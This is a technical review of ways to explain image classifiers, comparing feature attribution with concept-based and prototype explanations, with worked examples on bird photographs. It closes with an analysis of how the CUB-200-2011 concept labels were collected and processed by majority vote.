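# Concept-based and prototype explanations of deep networks, compared with feature attribution, and their reliance on labelled concept datasets

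## Three ways to explain what an image classifier decided

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as the species in a bird guide. The strongest classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the scores fit a large set of labelled photographs. Reading the numbers afterwards does not show why the network classified one photograph as a Blue Jay and another as an Indigo Bunting. The field that tries to explain such decisions is called interpretability, or explainable AI.

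Feature attribution gives each input feature, usually a pixel, a score for its contribution to one output. The scores can be shown as a heat map laid over the photograph. Concept-based methods explain the output in terms of concepts, which are properties that a person can name and recognise, such as "striped wing". Prototype networks explain the output by comparing the image with stored prototypes, which are vectors that each usually represent a patch of a training image.

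### The classifier in two steps

We can divide the classifier into two parts. The first turns the photograph into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents an image or a patch of it at a given layer of the network, and the second turns that embedding into class scores.

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses a bird classifier whose input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The network reduces the image to a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each. Each position corresponds roughly to a region of the photograph, though in standard networks its numbers can depend on most of the image. Many networks then pool the grid into a single vector. The remaining computation is often simple: the network calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding for each species and predicts the species with the highest total.

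In the notation of Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, the photograph is $x$, the embedding is $h$ and the list of class scores is $y$:

$$h = g(x), \qquad y = f(h) = f(g(x))$$

If $f$ is a weighted sum, the score of species $i$ is $y_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $w_i$ holds the weights for that species and $b_i$ is a constant. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same notation, $f(g(x))$, but its $g$ returns a list of named concepts rather than a general embedding.

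People cannot read $h$. They have no word for what its 37th number represents, and that number may well respond to several unrelated things. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) treat an interpretation as a function from a vector space of the model's pixels and internal values to a vector space of the concepts people think in. They concede that no such function will cover every human concept. Concept-based methods try to build this function. Feature attribution instead traces $y$ back to the pixels of $x$. Prototype networks measure distances inside the embedding space and then show the person a picture.

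### One Blue Jay, explained three times

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies a photograph of a Blue Jay, a songbird with a blue crest, a white chest and a black collar.

A feature attribution method returns one number per pixel, which can be displayed as a heat map. If the map is bright over the bird's head and dark over the branch and the sky, the viewer learns that the head pixels did the most to raise the Blue Jay score.

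A concept-based method returns a list of names with a verdict beside each: blue crown, present; crest, present; yellow belly, absent. (The crown is the top of the head. The example comes from Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, who test concept models on this species among others.)

A prototype network explains its decision with pairs of pictures. For example, it might pair the boxed head in the new photograph with the head of a Blue Jay from the training set, and give a score for how similar the network's embeddings of the two patches are.

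All three explanations could concern the same few hundred pixels of the bird. The heat map alone would help a lot in checking whether the classifier relies on a bird feeder in the background, but it would not help much in finding out whether the decision depended on colour or shape.

### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a network that has already been trained. For example, a birder might download a classifier and run a heat-map method on its Blue Jay prediction. A model is interpretable by design if it computes its prediction from the explanation itself, as when a network first scores "blue crown" and "crest" and then predicts the species using only those scores.

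Heat maps are mostly post hoc, meaning they explain a network that has already been trained. Concepts and prototypes can be either post hoc or built into the network. Kim and colleagues test a trained network for concepts, while Koh and colleagues train a network to pass every decision through them. Chen and colleagues build prototypes into the network, and *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) presents a way to obtain them from an existing one.

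In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for building explanations into the model. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the network would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misleads the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. Kim and colleagues answer, on practical grounds, that people who already own a model that works well may not want to pay for a new one. Kumar and Ahuja add that models with built-in explanations often perform worse. Rudin denies that this loss is inevitable, even for images.

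Researchers disagree about whether a built-in explanation needs checking at all. Kumar and Ahuja hold that merging the explanation with the model removes the need. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be verified. There is a precedent for their caution. Researchers took attention, a mechanism that weights the parts of an input, to be self-explanatory until later experiments cast doubt on it. Jacovi and Goldberg seem right about concept models. The Blue Jay score may follow by arithmetic from a number labelled "blue crown", but the arithmetic doesn't ensure that the number depends on the bird's crown.

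### One photograph or the whole class

An explanation is local if it covers a single prediction ("in this photograph, the pixels of the crest mattered most") and global if it covers a class or the whole model ("across Blue Jay photographs, a crest tends to raise the Blue Jay score").

Heat maps are local, meaning that each explains a single image, and Kim and colleagues object that they are hard to combine into a conclusion about a whole class. If the ears are brighter in one cat photograph's map than in another's, someone who wants to know how important ears are to the class "cat" has to look through the maps one by one and form an impression. Their own method gives one number for a concept and a class, such as stripes and zebras. Global explanations have a different limitation. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations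 through Concept Relevance Propagation* that a catalogue of everything a network can recognise doesn't show which of those things it used on a particular photograph.

### Faithfulness and ease of understanding

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output, and it is separate from how easy the explanation is to understand. "It has a blue crest" is easy to understand, but it is unfaithful if the network responded to the bird feeder. A complete printout of the network's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could understand the decision by reading it.

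Jacovi and Goldberg, who write about text classifiers, use a hypothetical system to distinguish useful explanations from faithful ones. The system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted words and distrust the highlighted punctuation, so they would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. A study in which people perform better with explanations is therefore evidence that the explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful.

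Kumar and Ahuja turn faithfulness into a quantity by asking how well one could recompute the class scores from the explanation alone. Let $E(x)$ be the explanation for photograph $x$. Let $s$, the surrogate, be a rule that turns an explanation back into scores, and let $d$ be a distance between two sets of scores. Then

$$\text{Faith}(E) = \int d\big(f(g(x)),\; s(E(x))\big)\,dx$$

adds up the mismatch over all possible inputs, so zero is a perfect result and larger values are worse. They want $s$ to be as simple as possible, because it stands for the arithmetic that a human reader would have to do in the head to get from the explanation to the prediction. A complicated surrogate can score well while the reader remains in the dark.

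An explanation can match a model's output and still be wrong about how the model reached it. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model that uses race could imitate the predictions fairly well, and anyone who treated it as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the original used race. Kumar and Ahuja start from the embedding rather than the raw input, which probably reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, since a set of concepts can reproduce the scores and still have misleading names.

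Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

### What a heat map leaves out

Heat maps remain the most common of the explanations that mark regions of an image, according to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025). They are popular because they work on a network that is already trained and need no list of concepts. But a heat map shows where the important pixels are without naming what the network recognised there, which led researchers to look for other methods. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) warns that a person may see one thing in the bright region when the network has responded to another.

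Achtibat and colleagues demonstrate this with an image of a Northern Flicker, an American woodpecker. The heat map marks the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether the colour of these parts mattered, their shape, or both. The researchers then split the map by the network's internal channels and collected example images for each channel. By this analysis, the most relevant feature for the prediction was the dotted texture of the plumage, mainly on the torso, whereas the heat map alone would have suggested the head.

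They also found that heat maps for birds almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. This is a more serious problem than a single ambiguous picture, because a map that looks the same for every bird can hardly explain why this one is a Blue Jay. Rudin gives an extreme example, a photograph of a dog for which the evidence maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

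### Where the vocabulary comes from

Concepts can describe what a classifier detected in an image, but someone or something must supply the vocabulary. Achtibat and colleagues named their channels "red spot" and "black eyes" based on their own subjective reading of the example images. Koh and colleagues need concept labels for the training images, which they take from CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with human labels for properties and body parts. Kim and colleagues need only a set of example pictures per concept, and in some experiments they used only 30 images from a search engine.

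Kumar and Ahuja object that such labels are costly and subjective, and that any fixed vocabulary can miss part of what the model does. For example, if the vocabulary omits "black collar", the explanation for a Blue Jay classifier that depends on the collar will be in terms of crowns and crests. One alternative is to extract recurring patterns from the embeddings without labels and name them later, but someone must then check whether the patterns match anything a person would recognise. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing the patterns with human-annotated attributes, so the evaluation still depends on labels.

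A language model can write the vocabulary instead. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) reproduces the Blue Jay descriptions that several such methods generated. One list includes "a black neck and head", while another describes a blue head with a black eyestripe and white cheeks. A third mentions a beak "perfect for cracking open nuts and seeds", which is a reasonable description of a Blue Jay's beak but not something a classifier could find in the pixels.

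Prototype networks can be trained without concept labels, because a prototype is a picture and needs no name, but evaluating the prototypes does require labels. Chen and colleagues train their network on species names, with no labels for parts or properties, although they crop the photographs to the bird using boxes that come with the dataset. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) defines two scores that are now commonly used to evaluate prototypes. Consistency measures whether a prototype lands on the same body part in different images, and stability measures whether it stays on that part after the image is disturbed. Both require a dataset in which people have marked the body parts.

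Few datasets have the part labels needed to score prototypes for consistency and stability. *OPAL* (2026), a prototype method, covers five benchmarks but reports these two scores only on CUB-200-2011, because the other four lack part labels. Removing two components from the method barely changed its accuracy but markedly lowered both scores, which is a good argument for having part labels. The scores could not have detected this decline on the other four benchmarks.

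Researchers use human labels to train many concept models and to evaluate prototypes and extracted concepts. Jacovi and Goldberg would object to using these labels to test faithfulness, because they bring in a person's view of what the model ought to do. A part label can show that a prototype matches heads, but not that the head determined the prediction.

Labels can also make a model look better than it is. Koh and colleagues give all photographs of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) find that these shared labels match what annotators recorded for the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. They also point out that a model that recognises the species could get every shared label right by looking up the species in a table, without checking features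 such as the crown. Bader and colleagues found this kind of behaviour when they gave a Blue Jay a yellow crown and a concept model still returned "blue crown". These findings raise the questions of which kind of explanation is true of the model that made the prediction, and how much of the apparent success comes from the labels.

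## How feature attribution scores pixels

Feature attribution doesn't use concept labels, so errors in them cannot affect it. However, its pixel scores may not accurately describe the network, and different methods can give different scores for the same photograph.

### The gradient

Let $F(x)$ be the network's score for one class, such as Blue Jay, where $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ lists the pixel values of the photograph. The gradient is the list of slopes $\partial F/\partial x_i$. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if pixel $i$ became slightly brighter while every other pixel stayed the same. One backward pass through the network, as in training, computes all the slopes.

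A slope measures how sensitive the class score is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributed. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the pixel's value. This works for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum, because $w_i x_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ added to the total. It can fail when features interact. For example, if $F = x_1 x_2$ and the input is $(2, 3)$, the slopes are 3 and 2, so gradient times input gives each feature a score of $2 \times 3 = 6$. The scores sum to 12, although $F$ is only 6, because each feature gets credit for the whole product.

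The gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though lowering $x$ to 0 would lower the output to 0. A classifier that is already almost certain of "Blue Jay" may be on a similar plateau, where making the crest slightly bluer doesn't change the output.

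### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with the plateau by collecting slopes along a path. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information. For images they use a black picture. The computer blends the baseline into the photograph in small steps, calculates the gradient at each step, averages the results, and multiplies each pixel's average slope by the difference between its value in the photograph and in the baseline:

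$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact value.

For $F = x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the path is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The slope for $x_1$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 3. The slope for $x_2$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, and multiplying by 3 also gives 3. The scores are $(3, 3)$, and their sum, 6, equals the change in $F$ from the baseline to the input.

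If the baseline moves to $(1, 1)$, the average slopes become 2 and 1.5, the differences from the baseline are 1 and 2, and the scores are $(2, 3)$. The scores again sum to the rise in $F$, which is now 5 because $F$ is 1 at the new baseline. The function and the input haven't changed, but $x_2$ now looks more important than $x_1$. Both results are correct, because the first divides up the rise from 0 to 6 and the second divides up the rise from 1 to 6.

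Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove four new characterisations. Even a correct uniqueness proof would not establish what a reader can safely infer from the scores, because it would show only which formula satisfies the axioms.

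### What the baseline means for a photograph

Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black image as the baseline because it contains no objects and gets a class score near zero. They accept that random noise would also work, but they expect black to show edges more cleanly.

Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, a perfectly black pixel in the Blue Jay's collar scores zero however much the network depends on it, and a nearly black pixel has its slope multiplied by a very small number. A white baseline causes the same problem for pixels in the white chest.

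A photograph has no neutral pixel value for "missing". Black, for example, may be the bird's actual colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compares several baselines and the assumptions implicit in each. Comparing a photograph with an all-black image may also do little to explain why the network preferred Blue Jay to Indigo Bunting.

### Shapley scores and LIME

Shapley scores come from the economics of sharing costs. Start with every feature at its baseline value, switch the features one at a time to their values in the photograph, and credit each with the change in $F$ at the moment of its switch. The result depends on the order, so the method averages over all $n!$ orders:

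$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[F\big(x_{P_\pi(i)\,\cup\,\{i\}}\big) - F\big(x_{P_\pi(i)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the orders, $P_\pi(i)$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in $\pi$, and $x_A$ is the photograph with every feature outside the set $A$ set to its baseline value.

In the product example with baseline $(0, 0)$, whichever feature switches last gets all 6, so the average over the two orders is $(3, 3)$, as with Integrated Gradients. The two methods differ for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers. At $(1, 3)$ with the same baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley scores split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

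Exact Shapley scores take too much computation for photographs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and even adding them in just one order would take 10,000 runs of the network. SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, therefore approximates the scores, which for images means blocking out groups of pixels. SHAP also commonly replaces the single baseline with an average over training examples.

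LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results. The weights are the scores. LIME needs no access to the inside of the network, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the network's output may be flat across the original input and all its altered copies.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops partway back through the network. It uses the grid of numbers in the last convolutional layer, such as the 7 by 7 grid in the bird classifier of Chen and colleagues. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th channel of that grid, a sheet with one number per position, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. The method averages the slopes of the class score over each sheet to get a weight for the channel, adds up the weighted sheets, and sets negative totals to zero:

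$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Software then stretches the small map over the photograph. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers a block 32 pixels wide, so the map can locate a bird's head but hardly an eyestripe.

*Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) compares the two styles on a photograph of a fireboat, where Integrated Gradients looks grainy and Grad-CAM smooth. Grad-CAM's map is smooth largely because it is enlarged from a coarse grid. The numbers at each grid position can depend on most of the image, so a bright cell doesn't prove that the network used only the pixels beneath it.

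### Maps of a network with random weights

For years, researchers often judged these methods by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests that a method should pass before anyone uses it for debugging ("saliency map" is another name for a heat map). In the model-randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the heat map at each stage. In the data-randomisation test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps hardly change, we cannot use them to find out what the network learned.

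"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested attribution methods on a large photograph classifier and smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing, and concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps looked much the same when every weight was random. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model.

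Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In its map for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Grad-CAM did not pass clearly either, because by one measure of visual similarity, its maps for the photograph classifier stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

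Other researchers soon disputed the tests. Binder, Weber and colleagues review the objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Sundararajan and Taly argued early on, in *A Note about* (2018), that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues traced the lingering outline to the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, which is the photograph itself when the baseline is black. When they left this factor out, the maps began to look random from the third randomised layer on. In a text classifier, randomisation changed the scores with or without the factor.

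Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had biased the test. If a photograph contains one centred object, an untrained network's map may highlight that object, and so may a correct map of a trained network. They built tasks where the right answer was known. In one, each image combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the untrained network's map highlighted both. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, showed the same difference and so passed this one.

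Binder and colleagues found a more basic flaw in the randomisation test. A map of random noise scores very well because it differs from every other map, including the next map of noise. Yet parts of a good map should sometimes stay the same. If the early layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, randomising the weights in later layers cannot make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay dark in both maps. When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of the image and measured how the output changed, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient, reversing their order in the randomisation test.

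A method that ignores the network is still useless for debugging, and a convincing picture is still no evidence that a method depends on the network. But how much a map changes under randomisation is a poor guide to how faithful it is, so the original ranking of methods does not hold.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a person who sees only the scores and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model near a particular input. For example, does brightening this pixel raise the Blue Jay score or lower it? Call the hypotheses $H_0$ and $H_1$. Specificity is the probability of keeping $H_0$ when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when $H_1$ is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that, for any rule that decides from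 the scores alone,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin already achieves equality, so the scores guarantee nothing better than a guess.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The baseline must also put some weight outside the neighbourhood the person is asking about, as a black image normally does. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition if the local behaviour isn't too complicated.

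An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires the same score for both, $F(1) - F(0) = 1$, but increasing the feature at the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the feature is irrelevant.

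The theorem is a worst-case result, so attribution might work better on a network trained on real photographs. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of three small image datasets. On images, every method, including the gradient and LIME, was close to random guessing both at finding the direction in which to change a pixel and at finding whether the pixel matters. The simpler methods sometimes did much better on tabular data. The image experiments are limited evidence against heat maps, because they tested individual pixels and few people read a heat map one pixel at a time, but the theorem also applies to groups of features.

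Despite the theorem, all the common methods work on linear models, and the gradient reliably distinguishes a model that responds to a small enough change in one feature from one that doesn't. Anyone who can run the model can also test a feature directly by changing it and looking at the output. In one of the paper's examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Grad-CAM falls outside the theorem because it is not complete, but it has no guarantee of its own.

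Attribution can also be unreliable when features vary together, as neighbouring pixels do. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attribution can fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scoring groups of features can avoid the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its worked cases include decision-tree models and a form of linear regression, so it is unclear how much the result matters for image networks.

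### Deletion tests and images with holes in them

A deletion test checks a heat map by removing the highest-scored pixels first, usually painting them a fixed colour, and rerunning the model after each step to record the class score. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-scored pixels first, so a faithful map should give a large area.

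In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues described a flaw in measuring the importance of pixels by blacking them out. An image of a Blue Jay with its head blacked out looks like nothing in the training data. The class score may drop because the head mattered or because the network responds unpredictably to such an image, and the test cannot separate these causes.

Insertion and deletion tests can give conflicting results, as they did for *AgroVisNet* (2026), a classifier of diseased crop leaves. On 200 test images, two versions of Grad-CAM beat a random ordering of pixels on insertion, with areas under the curve of 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902. They lost to it on deletion, where lower is better, with 0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225. The paper attributes this to evidence being spread over the whole leaf, so that plenty remains after the brightest region is removed. That may be right, but if the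 random ordering scattered small holes across the leaf, the strange texture could have lowered the score by itself.

Researchers have tried several fixes. ROAR retrains the model on the damaged images so that they resemble its training data, but the retrained model is no longer the one being explained. ROAD fills each gap with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses ROAD alongside a test that replaces pixels with an average colour, starting with the lowest-scored. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), ROAR can rank attribution methods differently depending on whether the highest-scored or lowest-scored pixels are removed first, and ROAD's results vary with the model and dataset. The fill colour can also change the ranking.

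More recent papers also find problems with the standard tests. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) finds that they often do poorly at distinguishing real attribution methods from random maps. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that a network can give a class a high score on a black input with no image content, so a high score doesn't prove that the network has recovered its original evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. One checks whether the attribution scores add up to the change in output, a test that Integrated Gradients passes by construction.

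### When attribution can be relied on

One answer is to train the model on the kind of alteration used in the test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effect of altering the input, and only if training covered alterations of that kind. For masking, the training data must have included masked text. The work concerns language models, but an image classifier could meet the same condition if its training included photographs with blanked-out patches. A deletion test would then be much fairer, although this doesn't help with a classifier already trained without such photographs.

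Another approach is to make a weaker claim. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) select image regions that are enough to preserve the prediction whatever the rest of the image contains, and the user sets how reliably this must hold. Calibrating the method doesn't require known correct explanations. In tests on six image datasets, patches of similar neighbouring pixels worked better than single pixels.

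Attribution still has strong practical advantages. Gradients and Integrated Gradients work on any differentiable model, LIME and Shapley scores need only a model's outputs, and none of them needs concept labels. The same methods can also explain the activation of a single extracted concept instead of a class score. User studies address the separate question of whether heat maps help people make better decisions.

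Attribution has also helped researchers find faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules and noticed that several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this to a flaw in the network's design. In a model that classifies questions, the scores showed that the model treated the word "charles" as a sign that a question expected a yes-or-no answer. A reader could check both findings without trusting the exact scores.

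I think heat maps are best used to suggest hypotheses to test. If the map of a Blue Jay photograph is bright over the bird feeder, one can replace the feeder with plausible foliage, run the classifier again and see whether the prediction changes. A property such as "striped wing" is a harder case because it depends on how pixels relate to one another, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic that the network applies to them.

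## CUB-200-2011 and the other datasets with labelled concepts

To find out whether a classifier uses a property such as "striped wing", researchers need photographs labelled as having striped wings or not, and such photographs are scarce. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts and then use them to predict the class. CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of bird photographs, appeared in 72 of the papers, and the next most popular dataset in 22. Much of what researchers believe about these models therefore depends on how CUB was labelled.

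### What CUB contains

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, describe 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 60 for most species. They searched Flickr for each species and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to filter the results. They mainly wanted a hard test of telling similar classes apart, and their own baseline correctly classified only 10.3% of uncropped photographs. They also hoped others would use the attributes for recognition, but they did not list explaining neural networks as a use.

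Each photograph comes with a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts, and labels for 312 binary attributes. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Wah and colleagues took the vocabulary from an online tool for identifying birds, so most attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of one body part.

The total number of attribute labels is

$$11{,}788 \times 312 = 3{,}677{,}856,$$

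or about 3.7 million. Workers made far fewer judgements than that. The form had one question per group, which makes 28 questions per photograph and about 330,000 in all, and each answer filled in eleven labels on average. A worker who chose "blue" for the crown also produced a row of "absent" labels for the other crown colours.

According to Koh and colleagues, a single crowd worker with no expertise in birds supplied each attribute label. The worker also rated their certainty on a scale that Saralajew and colleagues describe as running from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). Five workers marked each body part, and the dataset uses the median position. In *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) found that Mechanical Turk workers marked parts about as well as bird enthusiasts did but were much worse at naming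 species. The part keypoints are therefore probably more reliable than the attribute labels.

### From 312 attributes to 112 concepts

Koh and colleagues considered the individual labels too noisy to train on, because one worker may call a belly red while another calls it rufous, a reddish brown. They therefore processed the labels in two steps, and most later work on concept bottleneck models uses the processed labels.

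Koh and colleagues first took a majority vote within each species, labelling an attribute "present" in every photograph of the species if workers had marked it in more than half of them, and "absent" otherwise. They then removed any attribute present in fewer than 10 of the 200 species, which left 112 concepts.

If 35 of a species' 60 photographs have the label "yellow crown", the majority vote changes the other 25 labels from "absent" to "present". Some of those 25 may have been mistakes, which the vote corrects. But others may show females with brown crowns, or birds with their heads behind a leaf, and the new label is false for these. If only 29 photographs had the label, the vote would change all 29 to "absent".

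The original image-level labels were recorded separately for each photograph, and the vote turns them into class-level labels shared by the whole species. This removes most of the information, because the 1.3 million pairs of a photograph and a concept now take their labels from only $200 \times 112 = 22{,}400$ pairs of a species and a concept. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that hidden body parts and differences between sexes and ages break the assumption that all birds of a species share their attributes, but they regard it as mostly true for this dataset.

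### A perfect concept score without looking

A model that predicts the species and then outputs that species' shared labels gets all 112 concepts right whenever the species is right, including leg colour when the bird's legs are outside the image.

Such a model scores well even when it gets species wrong, because similar species share most of their concepts. If it identifies a fraction $a$ of the photographs correctly, and a wrongly chosen species matches the true one on a fraction $r$ of the concepts on average, then

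$$\text{concept accuracy} = a + (1 - a)\,r.$$

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts of one of their models separately, and it reaches 76% species accuracy and 96.6% concept accuracy. A pure lookup model with the same species accuracy would reach the same concept accuracy if $r$ were 0.86, meaning that a bird shares 96 of the 112 concepts with the species it is mistaken for. That seems plausible, since classifiers mostly confuse birds that look alike. The 96.6% concept accuracy is therefore no evidence against lookup, though the calculation doesn't show that the model works that way. Finding out whether it does requires tests on the trained models, such as Bader and colleagues' test with edited images of Blue Jays.

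### How often the two kinds of label disagree

Saralajew and colleagues found that the shared labels agree with the original ones 82% of the time, so the vote differs from the label given by the worker who saw the photograph in nearly one case in five, or about 240,000 times. Even that figure may overstate the quality of the shared labels, because two sets of labels that mostly read "absent" will often agree by chance, and Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent labels at about 1 to 9 for an average concept.

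Careless guessing doesn't explain much of the gap. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the answers with the highest certainty grade, about 55% of the pairs, agreement rose to just 84%. They offer three causes: body parts that are hidden or too small to see, variation within a species that the vote removes, and mistakes by workers, such as a tail attribute marked in a photograph that shows only the head.

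In about 64% of the disagreements, the worker marked the concept as present and the vote changed it to absent. A hidden part would normally produce the opposite pattern, because the worker would miss a concept that the species label marks as present. Hidden parts therefore explain some of the conflict, especially for wings and tails, but most of it must come from minority plumages, workers who name colours differently, or error.

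Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model that faithfully reported what each photograph shows would match the shared labels only about 82% of the time, and that a much higher score requires guessing from the species. This assumes that the single worker's label is correct. If a worker wrote "red" for a belly that most people would call rufous, a model that predicted rufous would match the shared label, so a faithful model could score above 82%. It is harder to see how it could reach the roughly 95% reported for published models, because some parts are out of sight and some birds differ from the majority of their species.

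### Species accuracy from the concepts alone

If a model predicts the species only from concepts, its accuracy depends on how much the concepts reveal about the species. Saralajew and colleagues measured this by training three kinds of classifier to name the species from the image-level labels of the 112 concepts, without the photographs. The best, a small neural network with two hidden layers, correctly identified 37.5% of the test birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing. A linear classifier and a set of decision trees did slightly worse, which suggests that the type of classifier was not the main reason for the low accuracy. Widely used concept models have reported accuracies above 70% on the same task.

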